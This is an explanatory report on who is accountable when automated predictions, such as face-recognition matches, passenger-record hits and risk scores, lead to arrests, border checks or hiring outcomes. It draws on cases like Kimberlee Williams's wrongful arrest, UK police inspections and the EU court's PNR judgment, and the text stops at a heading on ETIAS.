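# Who is accountable when an automated prediction leads to an arrest, a border refusal or a lost job

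## What does it mean to be accountable for a decision that starts with a prediction?

Police forces, border agencies and employers use software to estimate whether a face on a camera belongs to someone on a wanted list, how likely a suspect is to offend again, or how well an applicant suits a job. An employee usually looks at the estimate before anyone acts on it. If the estimate is wrong and nobody notices, the person may be arrested, be turned away at the border or lose a job. It is then hard to say who should answer for the harm. The company that supplied the software (the provider) took no action against the person, the organisation that uses it (the deployer) did not write it, and the employee who looked at the estimate probably chose neither the software nor its settings. Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding one responsible person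 when many contributed to a harm.

The word "prediction" covers more than forecasts. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain a term in the European Union's AI Act, describe a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value, made from known values supplied to the system. The unknown value can be a future event, such as whether a suspect will reoffend, or a present fact that nobody has yet checked, such as whether he is the man in a photograph.

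### The chain from data to record

Most of these cases run through the same stages: data, output, threshold, reviewer, decision, action and record. A trial of live face recognition at London railway stations, which the British Transport Police began in February 2026, has all of them. The data are the camera's pictures of passers-by and a watchlist of photographs of people who are wanted by the police or the courts, or who are under court-ordered conditions. NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm compares the pictures with the watchlist and produces an output. An output is anything the software produces about a person, such as a match, a score, a ranking or an alert. People choose the threshold, which is the score above which the software raises an alert. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the algorithm for two other police forces, recommended a setting that keeps false alerts to a minimum.

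An officer then acts as reviewer, compares the camera image with the person walking past, and decides whether to speak to them. The action is the stop. The record consists of the alert images, which the force deletes within 24 hours, and the ordinary CCTV footage, which it keeps for 31 days.

In recruitment, the data may be application forms, the output a ranking, the threshold a cut-off such as the top 50, and the action a rejection email. One person often handles several stages, as the officer at the station does. A stage can also be skipped, most obviously when nobody reviews the output.

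### A face match is an estimate

When someone says "the system recognised him", they are reporting the software's estimate that two images show the same person, not an established fact. According to a 2026 briefing from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database to give a similarity score. Some live systems used by police disregard scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how alike the faces are, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the images show the same person, which also depends on who is likely to be walking past.

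According to *Facial recognition technology* (2019), a paper from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an algorithm never returns a definitive result, so somebody has to define a threshold or a ranked list before there is a "match". A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, which link a person to someone else's identity, but it lets more wanted people through.

The setting also affects how often facial recognition produces false matches. An automated passport gate compares a traveller with a single photograph, under controlled light, to check whether they are the same person. A watchlist search compares a passer-by with everyone on the list, often without anyone knowing whether the passer-by is on it, and uses whatever angle and light the camera gets. FRA expects more false matches from live cameras for that reason.

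### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass a camera and the police want 10 of them. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not wanted | about 100 | about 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 99,891 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, point to the right person. The system wrongly flags just 0.1% of travellers who are not wanted, but they outnumber wanted travellers by almost ten thousand to one, so most alerts are false. The share of wanted people in the crowd is called the base rate. If it rose to 1,000 in 100,000, the same software with the same error rates would produce 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 90% would be right.

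Police now report error rates far below 0.1% for their systems. POST's figures for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, show that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, or 99.5%. The force also cites a false alert rate of 0.0003%, but the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* makes clear that this is a share of the more than three million faces scanned. The errors were about 0.5% of alerts, a rate more than a thousand times as high, and this is the figure an officer looking at an alert needs. Neither rate includes the wanted people who walked past unnoticed, since in the street nobody knows who they were. An average can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, an imbalance that the force called statistically insignificant, though ten cases are too few to show whether error rates differ between groups.

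The railway trial shows how much the base rate still matters at these low error rates. Between February and July 2026 the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also records a single false alert, from more than 470,000 people who walked past cameras in a street pilot in Croydon, south London. Both trials therefore had roughly one false alert per half million faces. But the Croydon cameras also led officers to many people they wanted, including 37 whom they arrested for breaching court-imposed conditions, while the railway trial found none. One alert is too few to calculate a meaningful percentage, and the station cameras may have missed people. Still, NeoFace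 M40 produced 209 alerts from some 900,000 faces in an Australian police trial, which suggests that how reliable an alert is depends a good deal on the watchlist, the place and the settings.

In the worked example, an officer who acted on every alert would needlessly stop about 100 people to find nine, and the officer's own check is the last chance to prevent those needless stops. At the Metropolitan Police's rates, the difficulty is instead that a reviewer may see around 200 correct alerts for each wrong one, and so has good reason to trust the next. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Experimenters have measured it in several professions.

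### Software that decides and software that advises

When a person reviews its output, the software appears only to advise. The European Commission treats a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, as a potential decision that people will evaluate. If the organisation applies recommendations automatically, they become decisions. The distinction matters legally because data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, which are those an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. Lawyers disagree about how much involvement is enough.

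One reason for the dispute is that a person can be involved in a decision without adding anything to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. That is fairly weak evidence on its own, since officers might also agree often with a tool that was often right. What they did when the rest of the file contradicted the tool would be stronger evidence.

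The line also blurs, however diligent the reviewer is, because a person may review only some of the cases. A recruiter who reads the top 50 of 2,000 ranked applications has reviewed 50 people. The ranking and the cut-off determined the outcome for the other 1,950, even if the employer sincerely describes the software as advisory. Similarly, in live face recognition, no officer looks at a comparison that scores below the threshold. Any error there benefits the person the system missed, while in hiring it harms the applicant.

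The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should by default treat the system as if it ran on its own, and supervise it accordingly. The EDPS does not call every recommendation tool an automated decision-maker. It also warns deployers against using the human in the process to deflect accountability for what the system does.

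### Four senses of "responsible"

People often treat several questions about accountability as one, and an incident in London helps to separate them. In 2024 a police van with face recognition cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson at London Bridge, and he could not leave for around 30 minutes, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*.

Causal responsibility for the stop means having helped to bring it about, which does not imply blame. The false match, the people who compiled the watchlist, whoever chose the threshold, and the officers who stopped him all helped to cause it.

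Blame requires that someone acted badly. An officer might have seen that the faces differed and carried on, or a manager might have accepted a threshold knowing it would produce too many errors. But everyone might also have followed a sensible procedure with reasonable care, and Thompson lost half an hour anyway. Some philosophers would call that a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

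Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch brought a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully, against the Metropolitan Police. The force had to justify its use of live facial recognition cameras before the High Court, and it won, as it announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. An organisation can therefore be fully accountable even if the court does not rule against it.

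Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Whether a force owes money to someone it stopped by mistake is a separate question from whether its general policy is lawful. Liability may depend on fault, as in negligence, but a legislature could also make deployers pay for every wrongful stop, however careful they had been.

### Bovens's account of accountability

Much of the research on algorithms treats accountability as a duty owed to a judging body, an idea that comes largely from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor may be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

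The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum can question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars have held that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never imposes, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because it covers bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

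The definition excludes some of what organisations call accountability. Consultation before a system goes live does not count, because an actor accounts for conduct that has already happened. Publishing information is not enough either. The British Transport Police announce their deployments online, put up signs and invite feedback through QR codes. These measures could help a forum, but they do not oblige anyone to answer its questions. The result of the station trial became public because the journalism group Liberty Investigates obtained the figures. The press is a forum in Bovens's scheme, though an informal one whose main sanction is embarrassment.

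Several forums may examine a single false match. A parliamentary committee could ask whether the programme is worth its cost, a court whether the stop was lawful, a data protection authority whether the force had tested the system properly, and a police disciplinary panel whether the officer met professional standards. They apply different criteria and may well reach different verdicts, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. *Computer Says No* (2021), a study of software that supports decisions inside organisations, follows earlier research in holding that responsibility is spread across the people involved at each stage of a system's life, and that they owe accounts both within the organisation and to outside bodies. On that view, the force may still have to account for its part after the officer has satisfied a sergeant.

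However, the two-party picture leaves out the person the output was about. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes adding the public as a third party beside actor and forum, because a regulator and a company can have an orderly relationship without involving the people harmed. Bovens partly anticipates this objection by allowing for accountability to citizens and interest groups. But he doubts that such groups are full forums, since they often lack the power to judge or sanction. Thompson's case tends to support his doubt, because a court had to make the force justify itself.

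Any forum also depends on the last stage of the chain, when records are kept or deleted. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that, on Bovens's model, any record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. Deleting those records undermines accountability. The railway force's short retention periods protect the privacy of half a million people who did nothing to attract police attention. But if a traveller complains six weeks after a mistaken stop, the alert image and camera footage will already have been deleted under the force's schedule.

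## How does a wrong alert become an arrest?

After a crime, someone can run a retrospective search, which compares a picture of the unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs of named people. The software returns the faces that score highest, usually as a list of candidates. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. But police have days or months to investigate a name before they arrest anyone, so they ought to catch a false match more easily than an officer beside a live camera, who has a few seconds to compare a passer-by with a photograph.

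Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 because of a false match that police had had more than a year to check. In April 2026 her lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, complained by letter to three police forces in Maryland. The ACLU's (2026) letter to Montgomery County quotes a bank's memo naming her, a detective's email and the application for charges. The lawyers were arguing her side, but the Washington Post examined police and court records, and its article, republished by The Daily Record (2026) as *‘That wasn’t me’*, agrees with their account on the main facts.

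### From a bank counter to a name

In late December 2019 a woman walked into a SunTrust bank in Potomac, Montgomery County, and used a forged cheque to withdraw cash from a customer's account. She came back the next day with a different hairstyle and clothes, and took about $17,000 in all. The bank's fraud investigator posted security camera pictures on CrimeDex, an online network where police and company investigators share bulletins about suspects. Another user replied that facial recognition software had returned Kimberlee Williams as a possible match.

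Nobody has publicly identified that user. CrimeDex's founder told the Post that the network runs no face searches itself, though its users can run their own and send in the results. Almost everything a reviewer would want to know about the search is therefore missing, including the software, the database, the threshold, which picture the user submitted, and how many other candidates came back. Some searches return hundreds of candidates, as the ACLU points out, and at most one of them can be the culprit. Someone who receives only a name by email can't tell whether it was at the top of a short list or whether somebody picked it from far down a long one.

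The bank's investigator could have asked for the full list. In his 3 March 2020 memo to Montgomery County police, he mentioned the software and said that comparing arrest photographs with the bank's pictures had confirmed the identification. He did not say who had made the comparison or how.

### How the tip lost its source

Ten days later he wrote to police in two neighbouring counties, Anne Arundel and Prince George's, where a woman had made similar withdrawals in January 2020. This time he did not mention the software. The explanation for the identification changed again when detectives wrote their own documents.

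| Document | How the writer explained the identification |
|---|---|
| Bank's memo to Montgomery County, 3 March 2020 | A CrimeDex reply "suggested, using facial recognition software, Kimberlee Williams" |
| Bank's memo to the other two counties, 13 March 2020 | The impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", a suspect in the earlier case |
| Anne Arundel police report, 1 April 2020 | The bank's phrase, copied word for word |
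| Montgomery application for charges | "The bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect" |
| Prince George's application for charges | Williams "was recognized from earlier ID Thefts the bank suffered" |

Williams was a suspect in the Montgomery case only because of the face search, but only the first document mentions facial recognition. Anyone who read the others would probably think a bank employee had recognized her from that earlier fraud, so a single guess now looked like repeated offending.

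A Montgomery detective came closest to stopping the error. On 20 April 2020 he emailed colleagues that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams, and that he would need to look into it and get "a separate verification". He copied in the Anne Arundel detective and a sergeant in Prince George's County. All three forces therefore had his doubts in writing fourteen months before the arrest, but the ACLU found no sign that anyone pursued them. A different Montgomery detective signed the application for charges, and Prince George's County also gave its case to someone who had not been sent the email. It is unclear whether either of them ever read it.

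In its letter to Anne Arundel County, the ACLU faults the detective for making no further inquiry despite an emailed warning. She had filed her report nearly three weeks before the warning arrived, so she could not have considered it in the report. But she could have asked from the start who had recognised Williams, and she had more than a year after the warning to revisit the question.

### What the detectives checked

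A detective in each of the three counties compared Williams's arrest photographs with the bank's pictures and decided that they showed the same woman. Two of them also cited her record of writing bad cheques in Oklahoma. That record may not be fully independent evidence for the match. If the unknown CrimeDex user searched a database of arrest photographs, as the bank's comparison suggests, everyone the software could have returned had an arrest record. Her record is somewhat stronger evidence because it was for cheque fraud, but the ACLU cites a federal appeals court ruling that similar past convictions cannot justify an arrest by themselves.

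Other facts in the files suggested that Williams was not involved. Her record listed a job in Oklahoma and earlier addresses in Ohio and Colorado, but no link to Maryland. The ACLU notes in its letter to Prince George's County that one of the frauds involved a cheque payable to a name with no connection to the victims' accounts, and that police appear never to have investigated that name. Williams's public Facebook posts placed her in Lawton, Oklahoma, over the Christmas when the woman was in the bank. According to the Post, no officer in any of the three counties reported checking where Williams had been.

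### From a warrant to six months in jail

In Maryland an official called a District Court commissioner relies on what the police write to decide whether they have probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. Anne Arundel County police presented this step as a safeguard in a statement to the Post, stressing that an independent judicial officer evaluates every charge. The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’* carries the statement in full. According to the ACLU, the Montgomery detective who applied for charges had seen the memo that mentioned facial recognition and left it out of his application. The ACLU's lawyers argue that he misled the court and that Williams could have sued for malicious prosecution if the time limit had not passed. The detective did not answer the Post's questions. Nobody had told police in the other two counties about a face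 search, so they could not disclose it.

Williams now faced 16 charges, 12 of them felonies, and anyone who handled the warrants later had an order to follow instead of a face match to question. On 23 June 2021, while her daughter was delivering food at Fort Sill, an army base near Lawton, guards checked Williams's identity documents and found a warrant. They could not see that it was based on a face search. She spent about three weeks in an Oklahoma jail before an officer took her to Maryland, where she says she had never been before.

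An officer in Montgomery County interviewed her that July and told her it was "very obvious" that she was the woman in the pictures. She offered to take a polygraph test and said relatives could confirm where she had been. Police could have checked her alibi with a few phone calls, but she stayed in jail for three months, until prosecutors dropped the case on 14 October. By then her lawyer was ready to call several alibi witnesses.

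Even then, Williams spent two more months in another jail, in Prince George's County, while prosecutors there and in Anne Arundel County kept their cases open. Their charges rested on the same identification, and the bank's second memo had explicitly linked them to the Montgomery case. The prosecutors dismissed the cases on 13 and 17 December. If the three offices had reviewed the identification together in October, they could have spared her most of that time in jail.

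### Why a second look can repeat the mistake

At least four people compared photographs of Williams with pictures of the woman in the bank before the arrest, and all of them accepted the match. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had picked her out of a crowd, because software had already selected her face for its resemblance to the culprit's.

In an invented example, the top candidate in 100 searches is the culprit 50 times and an innocent person the other 50. Reviewers compare the photographs and accept 95% of the true matches. The innocent candidates are the closest lookalikes in the database, and if reviewers accept 60% of them, they accept 30 innocent people along with 47 or 48 culprits. Only about 61% of the accepted matches are then right, up from 50% before the review, though the reviewers may well believe that they have made a match nearly certain. If the innocent candidates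 were strangers chosen at random, reviewers might wrongly accept 2% of them, or one person, and about 98% of the accepted matches would be right. A larger database makes the problem worse when the culprit is not in it, because it is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

On its case page, *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, the ACLU calls this kind of verification "worthless". That is a slight overstatement, because a comparison can rule out a candidate even when it cannot establish guilt. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, examined the photographs for the Post and said the women were clearly different people, with visible differences in their noses, eyes and moles. Wells knew that police had made a mistake, so laboratory studies of face matching better show how often reviewers without that knowledge miss such differences. But a detective who had looked for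 reasons to reject the match might have found them.

Showing the candidate to a witness does not solve the problem either. Police in the United States often use a line-up of six photos, one of the suspect and five of other people, known as fillers. A witness who guesses at random will pick the suspect about one time in six. The fillers protect an innocent suspect only if he resembles the culprit no more than they do. A face search removes that protection because it selects the person who looks most like the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit fairly well may be especially likely to choose him. A federal court made the same point in 2025 in a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after such a line-up. The city's police chief had conceded in 2023 that a lookalike can taint the procedure.

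Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, alleges that a wrong facial recognition match led to his arrest. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), by the ACLU, which represents him, sets out the claims in a lawsuit he filed that June. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy pictures through a statewide facial recognition system operated by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. The system returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then chose his photograph from a line-up, and police used the match and the worker's identification to obtain a warrant. They arrested him in August 2024.

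Dillon also alleges that police withheld evidence in his favour from the court. A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours' drive away and had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of automatic number plate readers found no trace of his car near the restaurant around the day of the crime. Prosecutors have dropped the charges against him, but the court has yet to test his allegations. If they are accurate, police did the sort of check that Williams's detectives skipped, and went ahead even though it pointed to Dillon's innocence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* quotes the complaint, in which Dillon's lawyers argue that police let the software "stand in for an investigation".

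Even a reviewer who already knows the suspect can confirm a wrong match. In 2022, transit police in Maryland asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a face match. The officer did so, then withdrew the identification too late to prevent Sawyer's arrest.

### What would count as a separate check

Police forces have long warned officers not to arrest on a face match alone. The ACLU says officers had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. A 2024 Maryland law prohibits police from using facial recognition as the sole basis for an arrest. Such a rule is weak because officers can claim to have followed it if they also compared the photographs themselves, as the detectives in Williams's case could have done. Montgomery County's current policy calls for "additional, independently obtained evidence" but does not specify whether a line-up or an officer's own comparison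 qualifies.

Evidence is independent of the match if it does not depend on what the suspect looks like. Phone location data, bank transactions, fingerprints and number plate records can show that the software found the wrong person. Michael King, an engineer who studies facial recognition at the Florida Institute of Technology, told the Post that officers should search for evidence of the candidate's innocence as well as guilt. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

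Indiana law bars police from holding a line-up after a face search unless they have other evidence against the person the search identified. Detroit adopted a similar policy when it settled a wrongful arrest lawsuit. The ACLU wants the Maryland forces to do the same and to stop relying on face searches by outsiders. A ban on relying on outside searches would have prevented the arrests of Williams and of Jason Killinger, whom an officer in Nevada arrested after a casino's system misidentified him. But it would also keep police from using outside tips that are correct. Requiring police to find out how an outsider made an identification, and to tell the court, would have exposed the weakness of the tip against Williams while still letting police use good tips.

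Police and defence lawyers can disagree about whether anyone checked a facial recognition match before an arrest. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Fargo's police told journalists that they had taken further investigative steps independent of AI. Her lawyer said in Fox News' *Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says* that detectives looked at her social media pages and did no other investigation. Looking at more photographs of the same face would be a further step, but it would still rely on the resemblance that produced the match. Lipps spent more than five months in custody, though the Fargo police chief pointed out that Tennessee had held her on a probation violation, so the false match may not explain all of that time.

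### How often this has happened

In an April 2026 article, Yu and Wessler, two of Williams's lawyers, counted her as the fourteenth person US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a false face match. By June, when Dillon sued, the ACLU's count had risen to 15. At least seven of the first 14 arrests followed a line-up that included a face from the search. Most of those arrested are Black, though Williams is white. In several cases, the person's body should have made police doubt the match even if the faces looked alike. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted.

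The count of fifteen cases is a minimum. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public because nobody had told her that software was involved, and the Post has found that police often do not disclose face searches to defendants or their lawyers. A person who pleads guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail may never be counted. New cases continue to emerge, such as the arrest of an innocent 38-year-old man by sheriff's officers in Jacksonville, reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). The fifteen cases can show how the checks fail, but they give no error rate, because nobody knows how many face searches US police carry out or how many arrests result from them.

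### What investigators in England and Wales believed

Britain has better figures on how police use these searches, though not on how many lead to wrongful arrests. All 43 forces in England and Wales can search custody photographs on the Police National Database. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, two people are supposed to review each match before anyone acts on it. A specially trained operator first examines the possible matches and passes any confirmed match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again and considers the rest of the evidence.

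The arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows how both reviews can fail. After a retrospective search flagged him, police arrested him for a burglary in a town he had never visited, according to *Facial Recognition*, a page by the campaign group Liberty. Big Brother Watch says that officers held him for nine hours. The police said that the officers had decided to arrest him based on their own visual assessment. That may be true, and it makes the officers, not the software, responsible for the arrest. But they assessed his face only because the search had produced it, so their judgement had the same weakness as the Maryland detectives' comparisons.

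In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services reported on the use of retrospective facial recognition by police forces and the National Crime Agency. Inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood that a match needs corroboration, but junior ones often did not. Some did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and only suggests a line of inquiry. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology and taken inappropriate action. Big Brother Watch goes further in its summary, saying that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate. Less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know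 how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, so the officers who understand the results least may receive a large share of them.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published a survey of 779 users of the database alongside the inspection. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the respondents may not be representative. Investigators who only receive the results may well understand them less than the respondents, who had access to the database.

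Audits ought to reveal how often such misunderstandings matter. Each force is supposed to examine 1% of its search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which inspectors cited, show how the forces did:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
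| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The groups add up to 43, so only 12 forces in England and Wales had met or exceeded the requirement. Chief constables of the other forces would have had little information about how often a search had led officers to the wrong person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found a related weakness when it audited five forces. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, the five forces complied better with the rules for live cameras than with those for retrospective searches, which attract less public attention.

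HMICFRS's announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the technology valuable and proportionate when officers use it appropriately, and the inspectors did not recommend that police stop using it. Officers can compare a picture with the custody photographs in seconds, and can identify missing or dead people as well as suspects. They also have less need to circulate a suspect's picture in the media, which can expose an innocent person. However, forces could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance, even though they make more than 300,000 requests a year. Two forces made over 25,000 each in the year to March 2026 while several made fewer than a thousand, which suggests that much of the use depends on local habit.

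The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, which call for clear national standards, better supervision of searches, stronger national and local governance, and more guidance and training, especially for investigators. It also pointed out that no comprehensive statute governs the technology, and that forces had kept some custody photographs they should have deleted. As a result, searches can return people whose photographs should no longer be in the database. Training might have helped a junior officer who took a match for proof, but it would not make a visual comparison independent of the search, so much depends on what the new standards accept as corroboration.

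### Who decides how close a match must be

According to an official summary of the *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Police National Database uses an algorithm that the Home Office procured from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, carried out the evaluation and in 2024 found bias in the algorithm's results. Police raised the match threshold in response, then lowered it again in November 2024. Liberty says some forces had lobbied to keep the biased system because the more accurate version produced fewer matches.

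A higher threshold usually produces fewer matches, which is not necessarily a loss. In another invented example, police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 400 of them. At a low threshold, 360 searches return the culprit and 500 return only innocent people. At a higher threshold, 300 return the culprit and 60 return only innocent people. Investigators would see the number of searches with a result fall from 860 to 360, and might conclude that the system had become much worse. But the share of results that included the culprit would have risen from 42% to 83%. The higher threshold would also miss 60 culprits whom the lower one found, which would matter to their victims. Laboratory tests can measure both effects, but how many false leads to accept for each additional culprit found is a policy decision.

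A low threshold can also put some groups at greater risk of a false match than others. If an algorithm tends to give higher scores to photos of two different Black women than to photos of two different white men, a single threshold will produce more false matches among Black women. In its letters about Williams, the ACLU cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which some algorithms falsely matched Asian and Black faces up to 100 times as often as other faces. Big Brother Watch says British police are still using settings that are more likely to misidentify women and Asian and Black people. The inspectorate says police have taken steps to address bias but need to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

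An investigator who receives a candidate list cannot tell any of this from looking at the faces, and for some time the regulator did not know either. The government published the laboratory's evaluation on 5 December 2025, together with a consultation on police use of facial recognition, according to a statement by the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the same day, the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. By then, police had been using the lowered threshold for about a year.

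### An alert that reviewers cancelled

Police may respond even when a reviewer correctly rejects an alert. In October 2025, a system designed to detect guns in camera footage raised an alert at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Reviewers reportedly cancelled the alert, but police came to the school anyway. Unlike in Williams's case, where nobody completed the check that one detective had proposed, the reviewers here seem to have checked the output correctly.

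When an alert goes to several people at once, each may start a response, and a cancellation stops only the responses of those who receive it and act on it. Anyone who has already called the police has to call them again to call off the response. A school could avoid this problem by sending each alert only to a reviewer and notifying everyone else once the reviewer confirms it, but the review would delay the response to a real gun.

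## How do automated alerts steer border and immigration decisions?

Automated alerts mainly influence which people border and immigration officials examine and what those officials suspect beforehand. The software seldom makes a refusal by itself. Officials can refuse a visa, question a traveller or detain someone without a trial, and the person may never learn that software had picked them out. In a criminal case, by contrast, a false face match will usually come before a prosecutor or a judge, who may drop the charge.

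### How the EU screens air passengers

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the itinerary, contact details and form of payment. Airlines collected these records for commercial reasons, but police now use them to look for behaviour they associate with crime, as *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (Kuşkonmaz, 2026) describes. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the records of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a passenger information unit, an office run by each member state. Member states can also include flights within the EU. The passengers need not be under suspicion, because the aim is to find people the police did not already suspect.

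Before the flight arrives or departs, the unit's software compares the records with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. It can also compare them with preset criteria, such as booking and travel patterns that investigators associate with trafficking. If a record matches, the software reports a "hit", and an employee of the unit examines it. If the employee confirms the hit, the unit sends it to the police or another authority, which decides whether to act.

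Most hits are wrong. The EU's highest court found that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers who checked the records rejected the hits against at least five out of six people the software had flagged. The court took its figures from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) on the directive.

These reviewers clearly did not approve everything the software flagged. Experience may have helped them, since someone who finds most hits wrong will expect the next one to be wrong, whereas officers using the Metropolitan Police's cameras find that only about one in 200 alerts is wrong. But the figure counts only the mistakes that reviewers caught, so it does not show how many of the remaining hits led police to an innocent passenger or how many dangerous travellers the software missed.

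### What the Court of Justice requires of the review

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of the system, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive was valid. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in Case C-817/19 upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The judges accepted that the software had identified some passengers who posed a risk. But because of the number of false hits, they held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

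A unit must therefore review every hit individually. Its staff must use objective criteria to check whether the passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software's results discriminate. If they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the hit on. The unit must document both the automated search and the review. The police may not act against anyone on the automated result alone, and if the reviewer disagrees with the software, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

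The CJEU also limited what the software may do. It can search only databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert, so a unit cannot search intelligence files for anything of interest. The criteria must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. They may not disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of ethnicity, religion or another protected characteristic, and units must keep revising them to reduce false hits.

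Because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the judges ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They added that an employee cannot properly review a hit, and the passenger may be unable to challenge it, if nobody can tell why the program reported it. It is less clear whether a unit could use machine learning to develop criteria that officials then approve and fix. Such criteria would be pre-determined, but the judges' objection to opacity would still apply if officials could not explain them.

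Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work so that they can decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. A passenger who does not know about a hit can hardly use these rights. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the judgment implies a duty to notify people once a reviewer has confirmed a hit, but neither the directive nor most national laws contain one.

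According to the same commentary, the judges never said how many false hits would be too many. If five wrong out of six is tolerable because reviewers catch them, it is hard to see why 99 out of 100 would not be. But even when reviewers catch a false hit, an official has already studied the travel records of somebody who has done nothing wrong.

Units have been slow to adapt. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, was still advising them nearly three years after the judgment. *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) was the board's second on the subject. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* page listed an evaluation of the directive as still under way.

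### ETIAS, which has not started

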